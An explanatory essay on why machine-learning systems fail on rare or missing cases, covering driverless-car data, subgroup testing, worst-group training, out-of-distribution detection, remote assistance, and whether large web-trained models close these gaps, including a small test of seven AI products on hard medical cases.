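Data sets can grow without becoming much more varied. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* reports that cars and pedestrians make up the overwhelming majority of labels in driving data, while emergency responders appear a few dozen times or fewer. Voxel51 argues that finding rare examples matters more than collecting new ones, but it sells software for working with such data, so its conclusion deserves some caution. The imbalance it describes is still to be expected, because the cars record whatever they pass.

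A company can legitimately reduce the number of edge cases it must handle by limiting where it operates. Waymo says none of the cities in its safety comparison gets appreciable snow. If its cars stay out of snow, snow is outside their intended use and is not an edge case. A company can't avoid school buses or roadworks this way, because every city has them.

Developers can also miss progress on edge cases that their test set leaves out. Suppose the engineers of the invented car, whose training and test data contain only dry and wet roads, spend six months collecting recordings of damp roads and cut the car's error rate on them from 30% to 15%. The average error on the road falls from 8.8% to just under 6%, but the error on the original test set stays at 1.25%. A manager who looks only at the test score will conclude that the engineers wasted six months, and may give the next budget to a team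 that makes a tiny improvement on dry roads.

Competition can make the problem worse. Koopman describes business pressure to put more robotaxis in more cities, which exposes them to more unfamiliar situations before engineers have dealt with the old ones. In his mailing list message, he adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison with human drivers.

These incentives are hard to measure because accident reports usually show what a system failed to handle, but much less often why nobody had collected the examples. Companies also have strong reasons to avoid accidents, which bring recalls, lawsuits and bans. But those penalties follow only if a gap in the data causes visible harm, while looking for the gap always takes time and money up front. A developer who searches for a year and finds nothing has little to show for it, even if the search was worthwhile.

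Keeping the results private makes the work even more expensive, because every company has to discover the same hazards for itself. In his 2018 talk, Koopman proposed that companies share data on scenarios and obstacles, and that independent assessors examine their safety. Once one company's cars had met a hazard that they encounter only once in a hundred billion miles, the other companies could prepare for it, though sharing would not reduce the number of rare hazards.

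## Which methods find or contain missing cases, and how well do they work?

Developers can't list every edge case, but they can look for gaps in advance and limit the harm from those they miss. The methods for finding gaps mostly work on situations that somebody has already suspected or recorded. Containment doesn't require listing the cases beforehand, but it often depends on the system detecting situations it can't handle, which learned systems do badly.

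### Reporting errors by subgroup

The simplest check is to split the test set by some feature and report an error rate for each part. For example, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds was right on 97.3% of test images, but on only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

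McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, argue that a company should write such figures into a product's requirements before engineering starts. If it waits, the team tends to settle for whatever its existing data can measure. As an example of a fairness requirement, they suggest statistically equivalent error rates across the relevant groups.

A company could meet that requirement simply by testing too few people, because error rates measured on small groups are uncertain. If a system makes no mistakes on 20 photographs of one group, its true error rate for that group could still be about 14%.

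Checking many small groups can produce false alarms. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 5% in every subgroup, and its developers check 100 subgroups with 20 photographs each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one subgroup will show an error rate of 20% or more by luck alone. The developers should test that subgroup again on new photographs before trying to fix anything.

The engineers shouldn't see the test data either. McGregor and Hostetler warn that even comparing several models' scores on the same data can start to fit the system to that data. A subgroup's reported error may then fall even if the system works no better for the people in it.

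### Searching for clusters of errors

Some programs search for subgroups with high error rates that nobody has thought to check. They turn each test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and then look for clusters with many errors. A person looks at each cluster and guesses what its images have in common, such as stop signs in snow.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested these guesses in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 computer science students sets of images from a network that detects everyday objects. Some sets came from two search programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the network's errors. A guess counted as correct if the network's accuracy on new images matching the description was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall.

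The students guessed correctly 35% of the time with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave the same description for just a quarter of the clusters.

Clusters that closely matched a description were no more reliable than others. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the guess was right 60% of the time, about the same as for all the clusters from the two programs. This is probably because the programs select for errors. A program might show 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza that the network got wrong and leave out 100 that it got right. Anyone who bought data based on that cluster could waste the money.

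Newer programs are designed to make the clusters easier to interpret. *HiBug2* (2025) describes images by their visible attributes before grouping them, because earlier programs often produced incoherent clusters. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first estimates named features, such as a bird's size, and then chooses a label from those features alone. *CB-SLICE* finds the features that most affect the network's wrong answers, then clusters the errors by those features.

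On Waterbirds, an average of 78% to 83% of the ten most typical images in CB-SLICE's best-matching cluster for each known problem group belonged to that group, compared with 62% to 72% for Domino on the same networks. This test was easier than the one a developer would face, because Konforti and colleagues had supplied labels for 112 bird features and for the background, and the explanation for the failures was already among those labels.

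The program also found a problem that nobody had planted. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the network misread some right-hand 3s as 2s. This is better evidence that such a search can find new problems.

None of these searches can find an error cluster in data that nobody has collected. If the test set contains no damp roads, the search has no damp-road errors to group. *HiBug2* notes that earlier work often overlooked errors outside the validation set (the data developers use to compare versions of a system), and tries to predict some of those errors.

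### Simulated and generated scenes

Developers can simulate some of the missing situations. They describe a scene, vary details such as speeds and positions, run the driving software in each version and count the collisions. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash without putting anyone at risk, and its own braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them. But the simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they could not reveal a failure to detect her.

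Newer simulators use learned programs to generate the video as well. In 2025 Nvidia researchers presented Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, which turns a layout of roads and vehicles into driving video under different conditions. They reported that adding such video to the training data improved lane and object detection. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program trained on a broad collection of videos. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant.

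A simulator can produce combinations its makers did not think of. If it contains kangaroos and roundabouts, a random search may put a kangaroo on a roundabout even though no engineer pictured one there. But a traditional simulator with no kangaroos will never produce one, however long the search runs. A generator trained on videos of much more than driving can produce a wider range of things, so Waymo's cars can encounter an elephant in simulation even if they have never seen one on the road.

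Engineers still have to decide what to ask a generator for, and they can only request cases they have already thought of, such as an elephant. A generator that chooses its own scenes will tend to produce what was common in its training videos. Developers can push it towards rare events, but then many of the results may be impossible or irrelevant.

The simulator also has to get the important details right. If a dog in the road is pulling on a thin cable held by somebody at the roadside, a simulator might draw the dog and the person accurately but leave out the cable. A car that drove between them would then pass the test. Somebody also has to decide what the car should have done, which is hardest in the strange scenes that make the simulator useful.

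### Learning from incidents

Incident databases collect failures that have already happened, so nobody has to think of them in advance. McGregor and Hostetler treat each incident as a chance to define a new kind of test. Developers collect or reconstruct examples of the situation, decide what a correct response would be, and run every later version of the system on those examples. Uber did something similar when it ran its revised software through a simulation of the Tempe crash.

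A shared database lets one company learn from another's accident, but only after the accident has happened. Many failures never enter a database because they cause no visible harm. The failures that are recorded may come from news reports, without the sensor recordings engineers would need to reproduce them.

A test based on one incident can also be too narrow. Waymo's software update for handling school buses fixed a conflict the company had found between instructions, but its cars kept passing stopped buses for other reasons. A better test would vary the bus's position, the surrounding traffic and the remote worker's answer.

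### Repairing a known gap

Once developers have found a gap, they can collect more examples to fill it, and the kind they need depends on how the system fails. Konforti and colleagues found some clusters in which the network had identified every important feature correctly but still chose the wrong label. This usually happened when the combination of features was rare in training, so more examples of that combination should help. The network that confused 3s with 2s needs more varied handwritten 3s.

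If new examples are hard to get, developers can make the existing ones count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ examples. Worst-group training minimises the average loss in whichever group $g$ currently has the highest, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in that group:

$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad \min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Worst-group:}\quad \min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

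The delivery robot's correction fixed all 40 images of a person lying in the road but caused 41 errors on parked bicycles, so ordinary training rejected it. The correction cuts the error rate for people in the road from 100% to zero. If there are 5,000 images of parked bicycles, it raises the error rate for bicycles by 0.8 percentage points, so worst-group training would strongly favour it.

To train a network this way, Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a weight. They raised the weights of groups with high losses during training, so examples from those groups had more influence on the parameters.

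At first this helped less than Sagawa and colleagues had hoped. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on the CelebA task of recognising blond hair it stayed at 41.1%. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training image, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the procedure had almost nothing to correct. The errors appeared only on new images. Worst-group training worked much better when they stopped it early or penalised large parameters, either of which kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly.

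After a wider search for good settings, they got these accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Extra weight for small groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Worst-group training also increases total errors. Out of 1,000 images in the original mix, a model trained the ordinary way misclassifies about 30, and one given worst-group training misclassifies about 65. Only about 12 of the 1,000 show waterbirds on land. If these are the worst group under ordinary training, worst-group training reduces the errors on them from about four to about one. In that case, it adds roughly a dozen errors on other images for each error it prevents on waterbirds on land.

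That is a poor trade-off for a birdwatching app used on the same mix of images. It could be an excellent one if the small group were people lying in the road, or if the group became much more common after the system's release.

### What later comparisons found

Waterbirds became a standard test, and many researchers have proposed other ways to improve worst-group accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets and trained more than 10,000 models. One of the most successful methods trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on more balanced data. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training when the developers have no group labels:

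| Data set | Kind of gap | Ordinary | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Few waterbirds on land | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Few blond men | 57.6% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Few examples of some groups | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | Some groups missing | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG | Unfamiliar backgrounds | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Living17 | Unfamiliar kinds of animal | 27.7% | 26.3% |

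The method helped a lot when the training data contained a few examples of the difficult group. When it contained none, the method made little difference, and the small gain on NICO++ is within the variation between runs. None of the other methods made much progress on missing groups either, and reweighting can't help when a group has no examples to weight.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer works. Earlier results had suggested that it could help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. When they controlled the balance of both data sets, retraining gave significant gains only if the new data were better balanced than the original training data. Their experiments didn't support their initial suspicion that the two-stage procedure itself helps. Last-layer retraining takes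 little compute, but it still needs a balanced data set.

A stronger network can also help, even when training doesn't treat groups differently. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a stronger network with ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 77.9%. On NICO++, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%, so the stronger network didn't help with the missing groups there.

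Worst-group training, as Sagawa and colleagues designed it, requires a group label for every training image, so somebody must define the groups first. Other methods train without these labels by giving extra weight to examples that an ordinary network gets wrong. But developers still have to choose among many versions of the trained network, and every method compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to do so.

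Yang and colleagues found that developers who don't know the true groups in their data can instead choose the version of a model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Developers always know the classes they want to predict, such as waterbird and landbird. On six data sets, this method gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 percentage points lower than choosing by the true groups. Choosing by average accuracy gave results 15.0 points lower.

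Even a correctly named group can contain a smaller, unnamed one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. Some of the original bird labels are also wrong, so small differences between methods on this data set probably don't mean much.

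### Recognising an unfamiliar input

For the gaps that remain, a system can try to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The detector scores how familiar each input looks, and the system rejects any input that scores below a threshold. For example, the cat-and-dog classifier gave the toaster very low scores before converting them into percentages, and a detector could use those original scores.

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) compared a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence with their improved version. They set the threshold for each so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. In one test, the simple detector also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while the improved version accepted 4.3%.

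Suppose a system gets 10,000 inputs and 1% are unfamiliar. The improved detector catches about 96 of those 100. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so 495 cases go to a person unnecessarily, about five in six of all the cases handed over. A stricter threshold would miss fewer unfamiliar inputs but send more familiar ones to a person.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. Liang and colleagues used some out-of-distribution images to choose the detector's settings, but a developer doesn't know what the next unfamiliar input will look like. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar things are probably harder to detect than unfamiliar objects such as toasters. For example, a person, a pole and a stop sign all look normal, and a detector may not notice that the person is holding the pole.

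### Abstention and remote help

Abstention is the broader practice of declining to decide. A system may abstain because an input is unfamiliar, or because it is familiar but unclear, such as a blurred photograph. If $p$ is the chance that the system's decision is wrong, $L$ is the cost of a wrong decision and $c$ is the cost of a handover, the system should hand over when

$$pL > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

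If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a handover, the system should hand over to a person whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. This assumes that the person gets the answer right. It also requires a good estimate of that chance, and the estimate is least reliable in edge cases. The overconfident Air Force target recogniser would probably still have made most of its mistakes even if its developers had set it to abstain below 80% confidence.

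Raising the match threshold is a form of abstention, and a system can abstain more often for some groups than for others. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police facial recognition software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the false positives but lowered the rate of correct results by about seven percentage points. At the higher threshold, the software missed Black volunteers more often than Asian ones.

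Driverless taxis often hand difficult decisions to remote workers. Koopman argues that these workers are essential to safety, even though companies tend to describe their help as optional advice. He lists four conditions for the arrangement to work:

1. The car has to know when to ask.
2. The worker has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call.
3. The worker needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
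4. The company has to keep workers' mistakes rare, because the car usually can't correct them.

When Waymo's taxi in Austin asked about the school bus, it met the first condition, but the worker's wrong answer broke the last.

The hardest problem to overcome with remote help is time. Koopman estimates that a remote worker may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. A car at 45 mph travels 660 feet in ten seconds. Uber's software recognised the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late for a remote worker to help. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped or can safely wait, but the car has to handle sudden dangers itself.

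Unnecessary requests for help also take up staff time. If 1,000 taxis each send six unnecessary requests an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the company needs 50 people just to answer them. That puts pressure on the company to let the cars handle more situations without help. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut came partly from requests about dark traffic lights, which the cars could already handle.

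### Narrowing the permitted use

Developers can also stop a system from doing what it does badly. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts people's pictures by content, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. When *Wired* tested the service in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned no results, even in a collection that contained pictures of them. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the service still could not find gorillas.

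By removing the "gorilla" label, Google accepted missing every real gorilla to be sure of never applying it to a person. This was a sensible emergency measure, because the false label is a serious insult, while a user who can't search for gorillas loses very little.

But removing a label doesn't teach the classifier to tell people from animals. If the training data had too few dark-skinned people, the gap could still cause errors under other labels. And Google could block the label only after someone had reported the problem. The block was still in place years later, which suggests that Google found it hard to be confident in any repair.

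The equivalent for a driverless car is to restrict its operational design domain, for example by keeping it off wet roads if its data come from dry ones. McGregor and Hostetler recommend starting with a scope small enough for the available test data to cover, then widening it as the system collects data in use. In their fictional example, a company wants to sell a device in 30 countries but has data from only one, so it sells the device there and runs pilot programmes in the other 29.

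This approach also eases a circular problem, since the best data about real use come from a system already in use. But the limits help only if they exclude the hazard, and Uber's fatal trip in Tempe was within all the company's limits. A car also has to notice when conditions change, such as when rain starts mid-trip, and be able to stop safely.

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, makes this kind of reasoning part of vehicle engineering. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without any component breaking. For example, a camera may work perfectly but feed a classifier that can't recognise a person in a yellow raincoat. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

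ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can address known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving, so that they can address them in the same ways.

Developers who follow the standard must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they set and justify the criteria themselves. They can't use the standard to determine how many hazardous scenarios they have yet to find, and they would have to drive impractically long distances to estimate the risk from the rarest and most serious ones.

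## Do larger models trained on more data remove the problem?

Larger models remove part of the problem. Vision models that learned from billions of web images correctly classify many pictures that older classifiers got wrong, and robots built on general models have tidied rooms that were not in their training data. But accuracy still tends to fall on things that are rare on the web or that people seldom put into words. On a set of difficult medical cases in 2026, seven AI products often made the same mistakes.

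### Why more data might help

Broad training data might help by including more situations. It might also teach a model enough about the world to work out what to do in a situation that no example covered. The evidence is stronger for the first explanation.

Newer vision models learn from collections of web images far larger than ImageNet's contest set, and from the text beside each image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of such models, says these collections broadly cover both everyday and rare concepts, but warns that they reproduce the web's stereotypes and geographic skew.

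Koopman's dog on an invisible leash illustrates the claim about reasoning. A model that had read about dogs and leashes might infer a leash from the dog's posture, even if its driving data contained no similar scene. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this combination of reasoning and general knowledge promising for rare driving scenes, but that is a hope about what the models could do rather than a measured result.

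### Gains on unfamiliar images

It has become difficult to test a web-trained model on unfamiliar images. Researchers used to add blur or noise to ordinary photographs, but these distortions, which were rare in ImageNet, are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with geometric shapes. Models and 19 people were asked to sort the distorted images into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

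The best model was right on 67.5% of the images and the best person on 55.2%. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A standard older network trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Size seems to matter as well as data. Of two networks trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, the larger scored 57.3% and the smaller 36.4%.

This is the best evidence that newer models handle unfamiliar images well, but it has limits. The people saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, and some models probably succeeded by using parts of the background that were still visible. Background may be enough to tell a boat from a chair, but not to tell whether a pedestrian is in the road.

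The models also still lose a lot of accuracy when relevant examples are missing from their training data. When Li and colleagues gave the larger LAION network extra training on images with the same six distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, so the distorted images had contained enough information for the network to do much better.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of coverage more directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They studied CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and that learns to match images with text. When they trained CLIP on natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on drawings. Many researchers had taken CLIP's large improvement over earlier models at recognising drawings as a sign that it could generalise to new styles. But at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION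 consisted of drawings, paintings and similar pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

A model that recognises drawings because its training data from the web included similar ones may not do well on something the web lacks. How the model learned therefore matters for edge cases, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only needs a program to recognise drawings.

### Robots and vehicles in new places

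A robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should be able to pick up blue ones without a new training set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to explain the appeal of building robots on general models, which already connect words with images. According to the survey, the hardest task for these robots is handling new combinations of scenes, objects and actions.

*π0.5* (2025) reports an encouraging result for a robot model tested in three real homes absent from its training data. The robots succeeded at putting dishes in sinks, laundry in baskets and items in drawers, and many of these tasks lasted two to five minutes. But even a perfect record in three homes would be compatible with failure in as many as 63% of homes, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

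Other work from 2025 found larger gaps. *VLA^2* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that robot models succeed much less often when an object's description or texture is absent from their training data. *GAE* (2025) attributes such failures to memorised movements, which stop working when the camera angle, the room or the object changes. Both papers offer a remedy, so their authors had some reason to stress the weakness. Zhao and colleagues let the robot look objects up on the web, which improved its results on their hardest simulated tasks. A web search can show a robot what a mug looks like, but probably not how hard to grip it.

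*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from Nvidia and a fairly demanding way to test it. The training and test data come from 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities, and all the test recordings come from outside the training regions. The researchers also test separately on difficult, rare cases. These tests are much better than testing on random recordings set aside from the same streets. Still, a new city mostly contains familiar situations, since a school bus in one American town looks much like a school bus in another. To find out how a model copes with a missing case, researchers would have to remove every school bus from its training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings.

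A system can also respond wrongly to situations it has encountered often. Waymo issued recalls over how its cars handled school buses and closed freeway lanes, both of which its fleet had encountered many times.

### Accuracy rises slowly with frequency

Large web collections cover concepts unevenly. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections, then tested 34 models on those concepts. They counted a training example only if both its caption and its image contained the concept. Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections.

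The models did better on common concepts, and the relation was roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the number of training examples of the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose $b$ is 10 points. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 raises accuracy by 10 points and takes 9,000 new examples, but the next 10 points take 90,000 and the 10 after that take 900,000. For something that appears only a few times on the web, no amount of further downloading may be enough.

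This is a correlation, and rare things may also be harder to recognise. The wormsnake, for example, was one of the rare concepts and is easy to confuse with other small snakes. Udandarao and colleagues did rule out similarity between the training and test images as the explanation. When they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, the models did worse overall, but the correlation with frequency remained. It also held for models trained entirely on computer-generated images.

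Later work gives better evidence that frequency itself matters. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that shows a CLIP model rare concepts more often. With half as many training samples, the model did better than the ordinary version on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones. The test images were equally hard for both versions, so their difficulty can't explain the improvement. Some common concepts still had low accuracy, so frequency is not the only influence.

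Language models show a similar pattern, at least when they are small. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested models trained on 10 million to 100 million words and found that they did much worse on rare words than on common ones. Training on more text improved results on rare words even when the model stayed the same size.

As of 2024, CLIP models were still less accurate on rare concepts than on ImageNet, but the gap was shrinking as models improved. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts and tried it on 40 CLIP models, whose accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

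### New combinations and unstated facts

One of the main reasons developers can't list edge cases in advance is that familiar parts can combine in so many ways. A model that could combine those parts correctly would not need an example of every combination. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP models could do this for objects. The researchers tested the models on photographs of objects that appeared separately in the training data but never together. The models matched captions to these photographs about as well as they did for familiar combinations.

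Their accuracy depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For two objects with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, this is

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \sqrt{f_1 f_2}$$

If one object appears in a million training images and the other in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is only 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rare object therefore limits the model's performance. A driving model needs enough pictures of kangaroos, though it may not need any of a kangaroo on a roundabout.

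Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether the right objects were present, but not how they were related. Their test would not distinguish Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign from his pedestrian with a hand on one.

Captions are a poor source for learning such relations because people leave out what seems obvious. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched the captions in LAION for four kinds of information and checked samples by hand. They then tested models on multiple-choice questions that needed each kind. Given a picture of a mug and a plate, a model might have to choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". For counting, some models gave a number directly instead. People got essentially all the questions right.

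| What the question tests | Share of LAION captions | Guessing | Large CLIP model | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 26.0% | 97.6% |
| What is absent | 0.1% | 25% | 13.2% | 64.7% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 50% | 59.0% | 97.0% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 11% | 60.0% | 88.2% |

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models that differed in size and training data. Scale helped with counting, barely helped with absence, and did not help with position or time. The models did worse than guessing on absence because they tended to ignore the word "not". Kamath and colleagues argue that scale can't be expected to fix these failures, since a larger collection of captions will leave out the same things.

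The paper's title looks too strong given the results for o1, a general model that had nearly solved two of the four problems by 2024, although its predecessor GPT-4o scored only 22.2% on absence. It is hard to tell how much scale contributed, because OpenAI has not disclosed its methods and may have used much better data or a different kind of training.

Deliberately collecting the missing kinds of data did work. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs with standard instructions, 2 captions correctly mentioned something absent from the photograph. When they explicitly asked for this kind of information, 52 did. They also trained an open model further on data with many more counting examples, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%.

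Models can also fail on common objects in unusual settings. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models yes-or-no questions about everyday objects that had an odd form or had little to do with the rest of the scene. The models did notably worse on these images than on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues had used other models to select images likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show how often the ten models fail in normal use. It does suggest that a model can recognize an object well in ordinary scenes and still miss it where it doesn't usually appear.

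### Seven products on 32 medical cases

Most of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, but more recent models did badly in an October 2026 test of medical edge cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven products on 32 real patient cases: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0. All but one case included an X-ray, another scan or a photograph. Doctors chose each case because it contained something they expected to defeat simple pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook or a patient history that conflicts with the X-ray.

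An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 answers against what had happened to the patients, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 answers (21%) passed. The best products passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5, too small a difference to rank them.

All seven products failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, every product missed a hidden second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the products chose the same wrong answer. None of them expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer in any case they failed.

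Some overlap would occur by chance. If each product failed 79% of cases independently, the expected number of cases that all seven failed would be

$$32 \times 0.79^7 \approx 6$$

The real figure was 11. Sharma and colleagues think the products fail together because their training data are similar, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Very hard cases would also make all seven products fail, even if their training data had no gap in common. No physicians took the test for comparison. The products also agreed on wrong answers partly because of the study's design, since several of the wrong options were answers that products had given when the question had no options.

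The test is small, and its designers chose difficult cases, so 79% is not an estimate of the everyday error rate. Each product's score is based on one answer per case. Six of the patients' cases appeared as both multiple-choice and open questions, and in 16 of 42 comparisons the same product passed one version and failed the other. The designers may offer testing on the 28 unpublished cases as a service, which gives them an interest in the result, although they publish the other four cases in full. Even so, the test is good evidence that fluent, current products can all miss something a specialist would consider decisive.

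### When many products share a gap

Models from different companies could have similar gaps if they are trained on similar data. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often concepts appeared in four web collections that different teams had gathered and filtered in different ways. The correlations between collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the frequencies rose and fell together perfectly. A concept that is rare in one collection is therefore likely to be rare in another.

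Errors are even more closely linked in products that run on the same model. A hospital might buy one program to read X-rays and another to check the first, without knowing that both suppliers use the same underlying model. If each program errs on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If half of each program's errors come from a shared gap, both will be wrong on just over 5%. The second program still catches some mistakes, but far fewer than the hospital expects.

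The Chinese face recognition programs that did well on East Asian faces show the value of variety among systems. An industry that builds on a handful of general models could lose some of that variety, but one repair to a shared model can reach every product that uses it.

### When nobody outside can inspect the data

Outsiders can confirm that a case is missing only if they can search the training data. Researchers could count the drawings in LAION because the collection is public. Lin and colleagues point out that most leading models that work with images and text are either closed or released only as parameters.

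Without access to the training data, an outsider who finds a failure can't tell whether examples were missing, rare, or plentiful but badly learned. The right fix depends on the cause. More examples would help if the case was missing, but might do nothing if several rules fit the data equally well. Success is just as hard to interpret, because a model that correctly handles a strange scene may have reasoned about it or may have learned from thousands of similar pictures.

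Researchers have to estimate indirectly what a model's training data contained. Lin and colleagues used other models' failures to guess which images were unfamiliar. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compares how accurately Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognizes different emotions with how often the words for those emotions appear in Google Books. Neither method can establish what a particular model learned from. For example, a word may be common in books even though clear photographs of the emotion are rare.

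The evidence so far suggests that the gaps have shrunk for objects and picture styles that are common on the web. They remain for rare things, facts that people don't write down, and physical skills that a robot can't learn from captions. They have also become harder to find. The owner of a cat-and-dog classifier could see from its list of labels that it had none for toasters. A general model has no such list, and its description of an X-ray may be just as fluent when it misses a second fracture.
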